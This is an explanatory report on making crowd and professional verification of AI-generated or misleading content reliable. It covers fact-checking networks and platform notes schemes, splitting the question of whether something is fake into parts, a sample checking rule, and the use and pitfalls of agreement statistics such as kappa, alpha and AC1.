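# Keeping distributed human verification of AI harms reliable at scale

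## Who checks AI-generated content, and what a reliable verdict is

Distributed verification is the practice of having many people, often strangers to one another, judge whether a picture, video, text or chatbot answer is AI-generated, misleading or harmful. These people are called checkers, and they may be volunteers, journalists, professional fact-checkers or paid raters. An item is the image, claim or answer they judge, and a verdict is the label the network publishes after combining their judgements. Networks rely on many checkers because there are far more items than experts. The persistent difficulty is that two checkers often judge the same item differently.

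Images from the weeks before Hungary's elections are a fair example of how false content spreads. After an incident heightened tension between Hungary's Viktor Orbán and Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelenskyy, images exaggerating its scale appeared on Facebook and X. Accounts known for vaccine-critical views helped spread them, and they circulated in Hungarian, Bulgarian, Italian, Romanian, Slovak and Czech. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, researchers and media-literacy specialists, reports that visual analysis and AI-detection tools proved the images false; the uniforms and vehicles in them were wrong.

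Suppose one of these images reaches two checkers separately. A volunteer in Bratislava knows that the incident happened, finds news reports of it, and accepts the post as roughly true. A fact-checker in Rome sees that the uniforms don't match photographs of the real force and calls the image a fake. They disagree because the volunteer judged the event and the fact-checker judged the image. They could also disagree about what the uniforms show, since an old photograph from another country would have the wrong uniforms too, and the post would then be misleading but not AI-generated.

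### The networks

Professional fact-checkers work for news agencies such as AFP or for specialised outlets such as Spain's Maldita.es. They pick a claim, trace it and publish an article that gives their verdict and the evidence for it. Associations such as the International Fact-Checking Network and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network hold their members to common standards. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking network, told the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) that the network has 55 member organisations covering every EU country and Norway. Readers can inspect the reasoning in each article, but articles take staff time, and newsrooms can write up only a small part of what circulates.

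When journalists can't verify content by ordinary methods, they turn to forensic specialists, who are the scarcest checkers. These specialists examine compression traces, lighting, voice patterns and other signals that newsrooms lack the equipment or training to read. Canetta told the EESC that AI-powered tools are necessary but not always reliable, so a doubtful detector score often doesn't help a reporter decide whether content is authentic. The human-rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which refers difficult cases to outside experts.

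Platform contributors are ordinary users of a social network who write short notes on other people's posts and rate one another's notes. X launched the first large scheme of this kind in 2021 under the name Birdwatch and now calls it Community Notes. A note becomes visible to everyone only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful.

Online communities that judge images for one another are looser still. On Reddit, someone posts a picture and asks whether AI made it, and other members answer in the comments with whatever reasons they have. Nobody has selected or tested these checkers, and there is often no formal verdict, only the opinion with the most votes.

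Companies and research groups pay raters to judge whether a chatbot's answer is false, insulting or dangerous, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train and test models, so a mistake that many raters share can carry over into a model's later behaviour.

Citizen science, in which members of the public help to collect or sort research data, faced a shortage of experts years earlier. Galaxy Zoo, which opened in 2007, asked volunteers to sort nearly a million galaxies by shape from telescope images, far more than a team of astronomers could get through. The organisers had to work out how many people should see each image, whose answers deserved more weight, and how to handle errors that volunteers shared. For instance, volunteers reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, and the excess persisted when the team showed them mirror images of the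 same galaxies, so it came from the volunteers. The methods that grew out of such projects also apply to AI content, but people who make fakes can study the checks and adapt to them, a problem that galaxy classification did not have.

### From paid fact-checkers to contributor notes

Since 2025 the largest platforms have relied more on contributors. YouTube had added a notes feature in 2024, according to Poynter (2025), and Meta and TikTok followed X's model a year later. Meta announced in January 2025 that notes would replace its paid fact-checking partnerships in the United States. TikTok presented its version, Footnotes, as an addition to professional fact-checking and kept its agreements with more than 20 fact-checking organisations. The Express Tribune reported that nearly 80,000 US users had qualified as Footnotes contributors by its launch.

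By September 2026 Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme and begun testing Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported that Meta was suggesting its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. To support the expansion, Meta cited figures from the United States, where the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated that this was about one note for every 28 contributors. The ratio is low in part because most people who sign up for any volunteer scheme contribute little, and in part because notes require agreement across opposing groups. On X, only about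 10% of the notes that contributors write meet that requirement.

Meta's Community Notes do not appear to cover the same posts as fact-checkers. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked for notes on the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% of AFP-debunked posts on X. Meta replied that its scheme is young and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old fact-checking programme. Both sets of figures can be right, because contributors may be correcting many posts that AFP never looked at. But comparing daily totals cannot show whether notes have replaced fact-checks, because the two groups are choosing different posts to check.

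The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because contributors often rely on published fact-checks when they write notes. If so, a platform that stops paying fact-checkers also removes some of the evidence its volunteers use, and the quality of notes could fall even if the volunteers stay the same.

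### How much there is to check

EDMO surveys its fact-checking organisations each month and counts the articles they published. In December 2025, 38 organisations published 1,605 articles, of which 252, or 16%, dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) called that a record and said such content is growing because it earns money from engagement and helps extremist or hostile groups polarise debate. The share dropped in August 2026 and recovered in September to 15%, or 235 of 1,525 articles from 35 organisations, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). The September items included videos of Ukrainians being forced into the army, false footage of floods in Nepal and Tibet, and an image of the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni wearing a Palestinian flag at the United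 Nations.

These percentages describe what fact-checkers wrote about, which differs from what people saw. Editors choose their subjects, several organisations may debunk the same video, and the number of respondents changes from month to month. If newsrooms were already working at capacity, the share could stay at 15% even as AI-made content increased greatly. The growth is clear over a longer period. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa surveyed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026.

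*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) provides the fullest count for a single platform. It covers 91,452 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a Community Note that raters had found helpful. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each note to decide whether it referred to AI-generated content, and identified 4,577 such posts (5.06%). After adjusting for the type of media, the size and age of the account and similar factors, the researchers found that these posts drew about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views than other misleading posts. They were also more often entertainment (30% against 17%). According to the abstract, they came from smaller accounts, but the averages in the paper's text show the opposite, with roughly 951,000 followers for accounts posting AI-generated content and 586,000 for the others.

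An earlier study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024), gives a much lower figure of about 0.2% of noted posts by September 2023. It identified 556 posts with synthetic images or videos from December 2022 to September 2023, which together had 1.5 billion views. The 0.2% and 5% figures can't be compared directly to measure growth, because Corsi, Marino and Wong searched the notes with a query, checked the results by hand, and included notes whether or not raters had found them helpful.

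AI-made content is also not always harmful. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, but found a substantive potential for specific harms, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, in only 46. Although the sample is not exhaustive, it shows that a network that publishes "AI-generated" as its verdict leaves open whether the item misleads anyone and, if so, whether that matters.

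### What makes a verdict reliable

Reliability is how often different checkers, or the same checkers at another time, give the same answer. Accuracy is how often the answer is true. Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, which is a true answer established independently of the checkers, for example from the photographer's original file or the record of the program that generated the image. A checker who calls authentic content AI-made raises a false alarm, and one who calls AI-made content authentic misses a fake. A false alarm can discredit a real photograph of a crime, while a missed fake leaves a fabrication in circulation with a verification network's approval.

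High reliability does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose five checkers look at a genuine photograph of a flood. The phone's software has smoothed the water and smeared the lettering on a shop sign, and all five have learned that smooth textures and garbled letters point to AI. They all answer "AI-made", so they agree completely but are wrong. Mistakes that checkers share in this way are called correlated errors. Adding more checkers who have learned the same rule does not cancel these errors, and it increases confidence in the wrong verdict without adding any information.

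Raw agreement can also flatter a network. Take two checkers who each call 90 out of 100 items authentic and 10 AI-made. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 items, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two checkers, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

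If the two checkers agree on 86 items, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would give, so 86% agreement is rather poor here.

To test their language model's labels, Drolsbach and Pröllochs had three trained research assistants independently judge 400 of the posts, a third of which the model had labelled AI-generated. The assistants saw each post with its Community Note, which often explained what was wrong with the picture. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two checkers, was 0.322, which Drolsbach and Pröllochs describe as fair. Their figures imply that any two assistants agreed on roughly 68% of the posts, compared with about 52% expected by chance.

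A disagreement of that size has large effects when what people are looking for is rare. The assistants answered "yes, AI-generated" for 75% of the posts that the model had labelled AI-generated, and for 22% of the others. The paper presents this as a sign that people and the model align well. But the others make up 95% of the full dataset, and 22% of them is about 19,000 posts. Taken at face value, the assistants' answers would put the share of AI-generated posts near 25%, five times the published figure. Many of those 19,000 would probably be false alarms, but there is no way to know how many because the study had no independent ground truth.

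Some of the gap may come from the wording of the task. The model had to decide whether a note referred to AI-generated content, while the assistants had to decide whether the post contained any. A contributor who corrects a false caption might not mention that the picture was AI-generated, in which case the model's "no" and an assistant's "yes" would both be correct.

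## Defining the question so that checkers answer the same one

Checkers can take the question "Is this fake?" in at least five ways. They may ask whether AI made the picture, whether someone altered it, whether the post shows it in the right context, whether the claim beside it is true, or whether the post leaves out something important. The volunteer in Bratislava and the fact-checker in Rome disagreed because they picked different questions, so a network has to choose the question for its checkers.

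### Splitting the question

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, met this problem when they combined the work of 104 fact-checking organisations, whose ratings include "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios". VeriTaS is a collection of 25,000 claims in 54 languages for testing automated fact-checkers. In place of the original ratings it has answers to four questions, which language models or human annotators take in this order:

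1. Authenticity: is the image or video a genuine recording? If not, the annotator can tag it as AI-generated, manipulated (a real recording that someone changed to alter its meaning) or forged (something a person invented by hand).
2. Contextualisation: does the post present the image or video as what it is?
3. Veracity: is the claim in the text true?
4. Context coverage: does the post include the facts that readers need to avoid a false impression?

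Each answer is a score from −1 (a certain no) to +1 (a certain yes), and 0 means that there is not enough information. Scores below −1/3 count as a no and scores above +1/3 as a yes. The overall score, which the researchers call integrity, is the lowest of three:

integrity = min(contextualisation, veracity, context coverage).

The formula does not include authenticity, so a post can show an AI-generated picture and still score well if it presents it as AI-generated. The annotator stops after answering no on contextualisation or veracity, because later answers would hardly change the result.

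In an invented example, a phone video shows water pouring down the steps of a metro station, with the caption "Prague metro, this morning". The video is real but was filmed in another city three years ago. A checker finds the original upload, sees no sign of editing and scores authenticity at +1. The date and place of that upload contradict the caption, so the checker scores contextualisation at −1. The checker stops there, and integrity is −1. A second checker who followed the scheme would also record a genuine video in a false context.

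Suppose instead that the checker can't find an earlier copy or identify the station. Contextualisation then scores 0 rather than a no, so the checker goes on to the claim. The transport operator confirms that a Prague station flooded that morning, and nothing important is missing, so veracity and context coverage both score +1. The overall score is the lowest of the three, 0, so the answer stays "not enough information". This seems right, since a true caption doesn't prove that the video shows the event.

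Stopping early can mislead readers, though. In the original version of the example, the checker never has to find out whether any Prague station flooded that morning. If one did, readers who see only "false" may conclude that the metro is running normally. A benchmark doesn't need that information, but a network that informs the public should probably answer all four questions.

To test the scheme, Rothermel and colleagues had people answer the same questions after reading the original fact-checks, and compared their answers with the language models'. Counting only yes, no and not enough information, people and models matched on 97.8% of veracity judgements, 91.3% of contextualisation judgements and 72.8% of authenticity judgements. Even the high figures need some caution, because the researchers had already discarded claims on which the models differed by more than one point, and in one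 phase they also discarded human answers that differed by that much. On context coverage the match was 99.1%, but about 98% of the published answers to that question are yes, so an annotator who always answered yes might do almost as well.

Authenticity came out worst partly because the definitions leave some cases open. If actors stage a robbery and a bystander films it, the recording is genuine, and checkers can catch the deception only through the question about context. A screenshot of a web page showing an AI-generated picture is also genuine, but establishing that helps little if the caption is about the picture. Rothermel and colleagues leave such cases to future work, but a network that receives them every week has to settle them.

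### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checking organisations sometimes rate the same claim on different scales, which offers a natural test of what happens when checkers lack a common question. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact, whose scale runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire", with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements up to four Pinocchios. For this comparison, two raters searched 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Fact Checker articles on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election, and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023, appendix *Matching claims*). The organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False".

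An early draft of the study gave a kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017). The draft drew mocking headlines for reporting that 14 of 70 statements had "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter (2017) went through the ratings and found no such case. Lim had converted both scales to five steps and then split them into a true half and a false half. When PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" and the Post chose two Pinocchios, the ratings were adjacent but fell on opposite sides of the split. Glenn Kessler of the Fact Checker told Poynter that the line between two and three Pinocchios is fuzzy. Forcing a yes or no makes small differences near the dividing line look like contradictions.

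In the largest comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Lee and colleagues collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software that searched for similar wording matched 749 Snopes claims to a PolitiFact claim. The two organisations had given the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

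| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different scales | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire", and PolitiFact does not |
| Different focus | 59 | On a supposed 21% pay rise for Congress, Snopes chose "False". PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen |
| Different claims | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact whether only one did |
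| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX's vaccination "Unproven", and PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
| Real conflict | 1 | The organisations disagreed about whom the politician Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a sentence on voter fraud |

In the 98 differences of scale, the organisations were often answering different questions. For the metro video, "Miscaptioned" describes the context and "False" describes the claim, so both can be correct. The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss because, even if the organisations agreed on the facts, they disagreed about which facts should decide the rating, and a reader would still see two verdicts.

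The study also makes the organisations look a little more consistent than they are, because it removes false matches only from the disagreements. When Lee and colleagues tried their software on Lim's hand-matched statements, about a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. At that rate, roughly 187 of the 749 matches would be false, but the researchers checked only the 228 differing ratings, where they found 57. Another 130 or so could remain among the 521 agreements, in cases where the organisations called two different claims "False". Removing those as well would leave the rate of identical ratings near 70%.

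Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, took 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated "Half True" or worse, and searched for them in the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading statements by Trump. They found that 116 (22.6%) were missing. The two organisations' severity ratings correlated at only 0.45, although most differences were a single step. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", just one was in the database.

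That near-perfect agreement on truth and falsehood is partly a product of the database, which includes only statements that the Post considered false or misleading. It omits both statements that the Post judged true and statements that it never examined. A random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements gives cleaner evidence. Snopes had checked 8 of them and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement was true.

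These results seem contradictory mainly because the researchers counted different things. Ratings of "False" and "Mostly False" count as disagreement if the labels must be identical, but as agreement if it only matters whether the claim is closer to true or to false. Professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other on that broader question. They often differ about how false a half-true statement is, and politicians who choose vague words make that harder to judge.

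A longer scale is unlikely to help. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings of political statements on scales with 3, 6 and 100 levels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and measures chance-corrected agreement among any number of checkers, was between 0.07 and 0.13 on all three. The ranking of the statements also differed between scales.

All the comparisons between organisations are weakened by how few claims get two checks. About one in ten did in Lim's study, and 6.4% in Lee and colleagues' study. The share was much higher for Markowitz and colleagues, but only because the Post had tried to log everything false that one president said. Claims that two organisations check are probably prominent ones with plenty of public evidence, so agreement on them may not extend to the rest. The checks also aren't always independent. In the DMX case, PolitiFact's article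 cited Snopes's.

Researchers can avoid this selection problem by giving every checker the same items. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research each of 207 news articles. In a more recent test, described in *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026), three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This is lower than the 70% for Snopes and PolitiFact, as we would expect if the claims that more than one organisation checks tend to be easier, but the two figures come from different rating tasks.

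### How strictly to apply the standard

Checkers can share a question and still disagree about how much evidence a "yes" requires. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *NewsBench* while building a test of how well chatbots answer questions about news and politics. They split chatbot answers into single verifiable claims and asked specialists with fact-checking experience to mark each one true or false. The guidelines told the specialists to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark all other claims "true", including ambiguous ones. On a test set of about 300 claims, the specialists' alpha was only 0.39.

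The experts also recorded their reasoning. Wilde and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how strictly each expert judged the claims, and found that the experts rarely disputed the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can read the same government speeches and still disagree about whether enough states said this to count as "most".

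The choice of answers may have made this worse. An expert who finds a claim poorly supported has to decide whether to mark it false, and each expert will draw that line in a different place. A "true" rating is also hard to interpret, because it covers both well-supported claims and claims that nobody could refute. A senior fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false, and found that in 60% of cases the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Checkers evidently need a specific rule for judging claims that use words like "all" and "most".

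Better definitions helped with a narrower task. Experts sorted the sources that chatbots cited into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined its guidelines. Experts who had not helped develop the guidelines reached 0.83 on new sources.

How much definitions help seems to depend on the evidence. For *TSVer* (2025), annotators checked claims against statistics over time and reached a kappa of 0.77 on a four-way verdict. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims against the same research abstracts, and their agreement remained low after several rounds of work on the instructions. Five claims are too few to generalise from, but the result suggests that checkers will still disagree on some questions however carefully a network words them.

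### Which answers to offer

Fact-checkers rarely tell readers that something is true. Wack and Warren examined FACTors, a dataset of 118,112 claims from English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025. About 8% of the claims with a usable verdict were rated "true", or 11% including "Mostly True". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. Wisconsin Watch was the exception at 73.7%, because it gives yes-or-no answers to readers' questions.

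The public doubts true things much more often than these figures suggest. Wack and Warren also collected posts on X from January and February 2026 where users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the content was true. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Its verdicts can be wrong, but in a sample of several hundred, a model from the company Perplexity agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Only 5% of the questions were about whether a picture or video was authentic, which is a bigger limitation for a network that checks images.

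A network should still offer "authentic" as an answer. Without it, when the network publishes nothing about an item, readers can't tell whether checkers confirmed it or nobody looked. Checkers who can only publish bad news may also come to treat "fake" as the default, which leads to false alarms. But the label should specify what is authentic, because readers of the metro post could take "authentic" alone as approval of the caption.

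Checkers also need a "cannot tell" option. Snopes's "Unproven" was a reasonable answer on the day the DMX rumour spread, and a choice between true and false would have forced a guess. The annotators for *TSVer* could choose between "not enough info" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". This distinction is useful because someone can look for missing evidence, but more searching may not settle a conflict between good sources.

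Every middle answer, such as "mixed", reduces agreement somewhat. Wack and Warren had two people classify 100 of Grok's replies as true, false, mixed or declined. On the replies that both people called true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Across all four categories they agreed on 84%, and nearly all the disputes were about whether a reply was mixed. Checkers can also choose "cannot tell" to avoid difficult work. The annotators for VeriTaS had to explain in writing why they were unsure whenever they felt less than "rather certain", so an unsure answer took at least as much effort as a firm one.

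### A sample rule

A network that checks images and videos on social media could start from a written rule of roughly this length:

Each checker should assess one image or video together with the text of its post, and write the post's main claim in one sentence before looking for evidence. The checker should then answer four questions, even if an earlier answer shows that the post is misleading. The first question is whether the image or video is authentic, AI-made, AI-altered or altered by other means. It is authentic if a camera recorded the scene and any processing changed only its size, colour, brightness or sharpness, or added a logo. It is AI-made if a generative tool created the whole scene, and AI-altered if a generative tool added or replaced part of a real recording. The second question is whether the context is right or wrong, and "wrong" requires evidence of a different place,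 date, person or event. The third is whether the main claim is true or false, and either answer requires evidence that another checker can open. "Most" means more than half, and one exception makes "all" false. The fourth is whether anything is missing, and a checker who answers yes should name the missing fact and explain how it would change a reader's conclusion. Checkers can answer "cannot tell" to any of the four questions, but they should then list what they looked up and what would settle the question.

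For the metro item, the network would publish "authentic video, wrong place and date" and say whether a Prague station had flooded that morning. The rule also needs examples of borderline cases, because checkers will disagree about those.

| Borderline item | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A phone's software has smoothed the water in a real photograph of a flood | Authentic | The processing changed the sharpness of the scene and added nothing to it |
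| Someone has used a generative tool to sharpen a blurred face | AI-altered | The tool invented features that the camera did not record |
| Actors stage a robbery, and the post calls it real | Authentic, wrong context | The camera recorded what happened, but the post misdescribes it |
| A screenshot shows an AI-made picture on a website, and the caption is about the picture | AI-made | Checkers judge whatever the caption refers to |
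| A real photograph of an old flood illustrates a post about flood risk in general | Authentic, right context | The post does not present it as a particular flood |

Other networks could reasonably decide some of these differently. VeriTaS, for example, uses "not enough information" when a picture is only loosely related to the text, as in the last row. Reliability depends on giving all checkers in a network the same answer to refer to.

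Before the rule takes effect, several checkers should separately answer the same few dozen items and give a short reason for each answer. An editor then sorts the disagreements by cause. If two checkers wrote down different claims, the instruction about stating the claim needs work. If they had the same evidence but applied different thresholds, the editor decides the case and adds it to the examples. If one found evidence that the other missed, the wording is probably fine, but the search needs attention. Disagreements about how harmful an item is should be sorted separately, because people may disagree about harm even when the definition is clear.

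People who did not help write the revised rule should then try it on new items, as Wilde and colleagues' experts did. Testing it on the old items would prove little, since the rule's new examples come from them. The trial can also show whether newcomers can learn the rule. Rothermel and colleagues recruited 46 people online, showed them a tutorial and required them to answer all ten quiz questions correctly. Only 24 passed both the quiz and a review of their work. Some of the others may have been careless, but a network that loses half its volunteers at this stage should check for unclear wording before blaming them.

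Each version of the rule should have a number, and each verdict should include the number of the version the checkers used. The network can then change the wording at set times and recheck the verdicts that a change affects. If agreement on a question is still low after two or three revisions, the network would do better to publish the evidence on that question without a verdict.

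## Measuring whether checkers agree and whether they are right

A network with a written rule can test how consistently checkers apply it by giving several of them the same items. The result depends heavily on the measure. Two checkers who agree on 92 of 100 items can have a kappa of 0.29 or 0.84, depending on how often they answer "AI-made".

### Kappa, alpha and AC1

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the standard formulas. Percentage agreement, Pₒ, is the share of items on which two checkers give the same answer. Kappa, as before, compares it with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

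κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

With two possible answers, Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that the first and second checker call AI-made.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn at random from all the checkers' answers. For plain labels, the disagreement is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match. On an ordered scale, the disagreement between "true" and "false" can be larger than that between "true" and "mostly true". Alpha works even when some checkers skip items, which makes it suitable for volunteers. "Cannot tell" is an answer, not a skipped item, so it belongs in the calculation.

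The table shows two pairs of checkers. Each pair disagrees about 8 items out of 100.

| | AI-made is rare | Labels evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say AI-made | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says AI-made | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says AI-made | 4 | 4 |
| Both say authentic | 90 | 46 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
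| Alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When AI-made items are rare, both checkers call nearly everything authentic, so random labels would already match on about 88.7 of 100 items. The checkers matched on only 3.3 more, out of a possible 11.3, which gives a kappa of 0.29. With evenly split labels, random labels would match on 50 items. The checkers matched on 42 more, out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.84.

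Kappa is also unstable when labels are rare. If the first pair had agreed on 3 items as AI-made instead of 2, and each had still marked 6 in total, kappa would have been 0.47. This is a good reason to follow James's advice to publish a confidence interval with any agreement figure.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid the sharp drop. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. When there are two possible answers, the term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "AI-made" among all answers given. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the term never exceeds 0.5. In the rare-label example it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.11, so AC1 is 0.91.

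However, a high AC1 can be nearly meaningless. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it can be positive even when people label independently. If two checkers each pick 6 of the 100 items at random and call them AI-made, their expected agreement is 88.7%. That gives an AC1 of about 0.87, barely below the real checkers' 0.91.

Calculating agreement separately for each label makes it easier to see what happened. The first pair gave 12 "AI-made" answers between them, and the other checker agreed with 4 of these (33%). They gave 188 "authentic" answers, and the other checker agreed with 180 (96%). Menzner and Leidner recommend inspecting both figures alongside any overall one. They also advise choosing the main measure in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

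### Rare labels in real studies

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic service that uses AI to answer questions about the European Union. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria. At least two students reviewed each of 82 answers. They agreed 73.5% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations (things the AI had made up), but after correcting for chance, agreement was −0.21 by kappa, −0.14 by alpha and 0.66 by AC1.

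Einarsson and colleagues attribute the negative kappa to the rarity of reported hallucinations and rely on AC1 instead. But their figures imply that a reviewer reported hallucinations in roughly one answer in eight, and that two reviewers almost never reported them in the same answer. With 82 answers, chance would produce only one or two shared reports, so the data don't show that the reviewers agreed less often than chance would predict. Still, the result gives little reason to trust a single reviewer's report of a hallucination.

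In the same study, the students agreed 75.6% of the time on whether an answer's sources were relevant, with a kappa of 0.49 and an AC1 of 0.53. The hallucination question would be more reliable than this one if ranked by AC1, even though reviewers hardly ever agreed on where the hallucinations were.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found a similar gap among specialists. They asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of papers in their own fields. The scientists had written guidelines but no training session. On whether a criticism was correct, pairs of scientists gave these results:

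| Who wrote the criticism | Criticisms judged twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewer | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The two rows have similar percentage agreement and AC1. But the figures imply that when one scientist called a human-written criticism incorrect, the second agreed only about a fifth of the time, compared with about half the time for AI-written criticisms. Kappa reflects this difference, which matters when a network acts on the rare answer, for instance by labelling a photograph as fake.

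Kappa is zero if one checker gives every item the same answer. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described in social media comments, where one annotator used only the common label. The zero is at least partly informative, although the researchers treat it as an artefact of unbalanced labels. A checker who calls every item authentic doesn't help find the fakes, however often other checkers agree with them.

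Statisticians still disagree about which measure is right. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts Gwet's objection that kappa calculates chance agreement as though checkers had assigned every label at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve when the items being judged are very alike. Kraemer's point seems more relevant to a network whose whole task is to tell a few fakes from many authentic items. Agreement on the common label matters more in work like aircraft inspection, Menzner and Leidner's example, where engineers should leave most boxes on a defect checklist unticked.

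### Low agreement and useful averages

Combined answers can still be useful when individuals agree little, as with the crowd workers in *In Crowd Veritas*, whose alphas ranged only from 0.066 to 0.131. In their experiment, first reported in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), about 600 American workers rated 180 statements by US and Australian politicians, with ten workers per statement on each of the three scales. Two later studies of crowd workers also found low agreement, with alphas of 0.02 to 0.08 in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) and 0.15 to 0.3 for claims about COVID-19 in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021).

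The averages of ten ratings did better. When Roitero and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six levels into a true half and a false half, the average ratings of the two halves differed clearly on all three rating scales. But the averages barely separated neighbouring levels, and those for "Pants on Fire" were much like those for "False".

Averaging helps because each rating mixes something that workers broadly share, such as a sense that a claim is doubtful, with personal guesses and habits. If the personal part is independent from worker to worker, its variance in an average of ten is a tenth of what it is in one rating, while the shared part remains. If r is the reliability of one rating and k the number of raters, the reliability of the average is

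kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If alpha is treated as r, the average of ten raters' scores should have a reliability of about 0.41 to 0.60 when alpha is 0.066 to 0.131. The experiment allows a rough check of this prediction because different workers used each scale. Their ratings correlated between scales at 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones, close to the predicted range.

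A reliability of 0.5 is enough to show that true statements score higher than false ones as a group, but many individual statements will still score too high or too low. The formula also counts prejudices that checkers share as reliability, so a high figure can hide correlated errors. A network needs items with known answers to find those errors.

### Known-answer items

A network can test checkers by mixing known-answer items, whose true labels it has already established, into their ordinary work. Roitero and colleagues gave each worker two such items, one obviously true statement and one obviously false. Workers had to rate the false one lower and spend at least two seconds on each statement. Depending on the rating scale, between 12% and 22% of the workers who started the task failed these checks. Over half of those who started abandoned the task, so the workers who failed made up between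 a quarter and nearly half of those who stayed.

Obvious items like these catch people who click at random, but they are a poor test of whether a careful worker can judge a difficult claim. To measure accuracy, a network needs items as hard as its ordinary ones.

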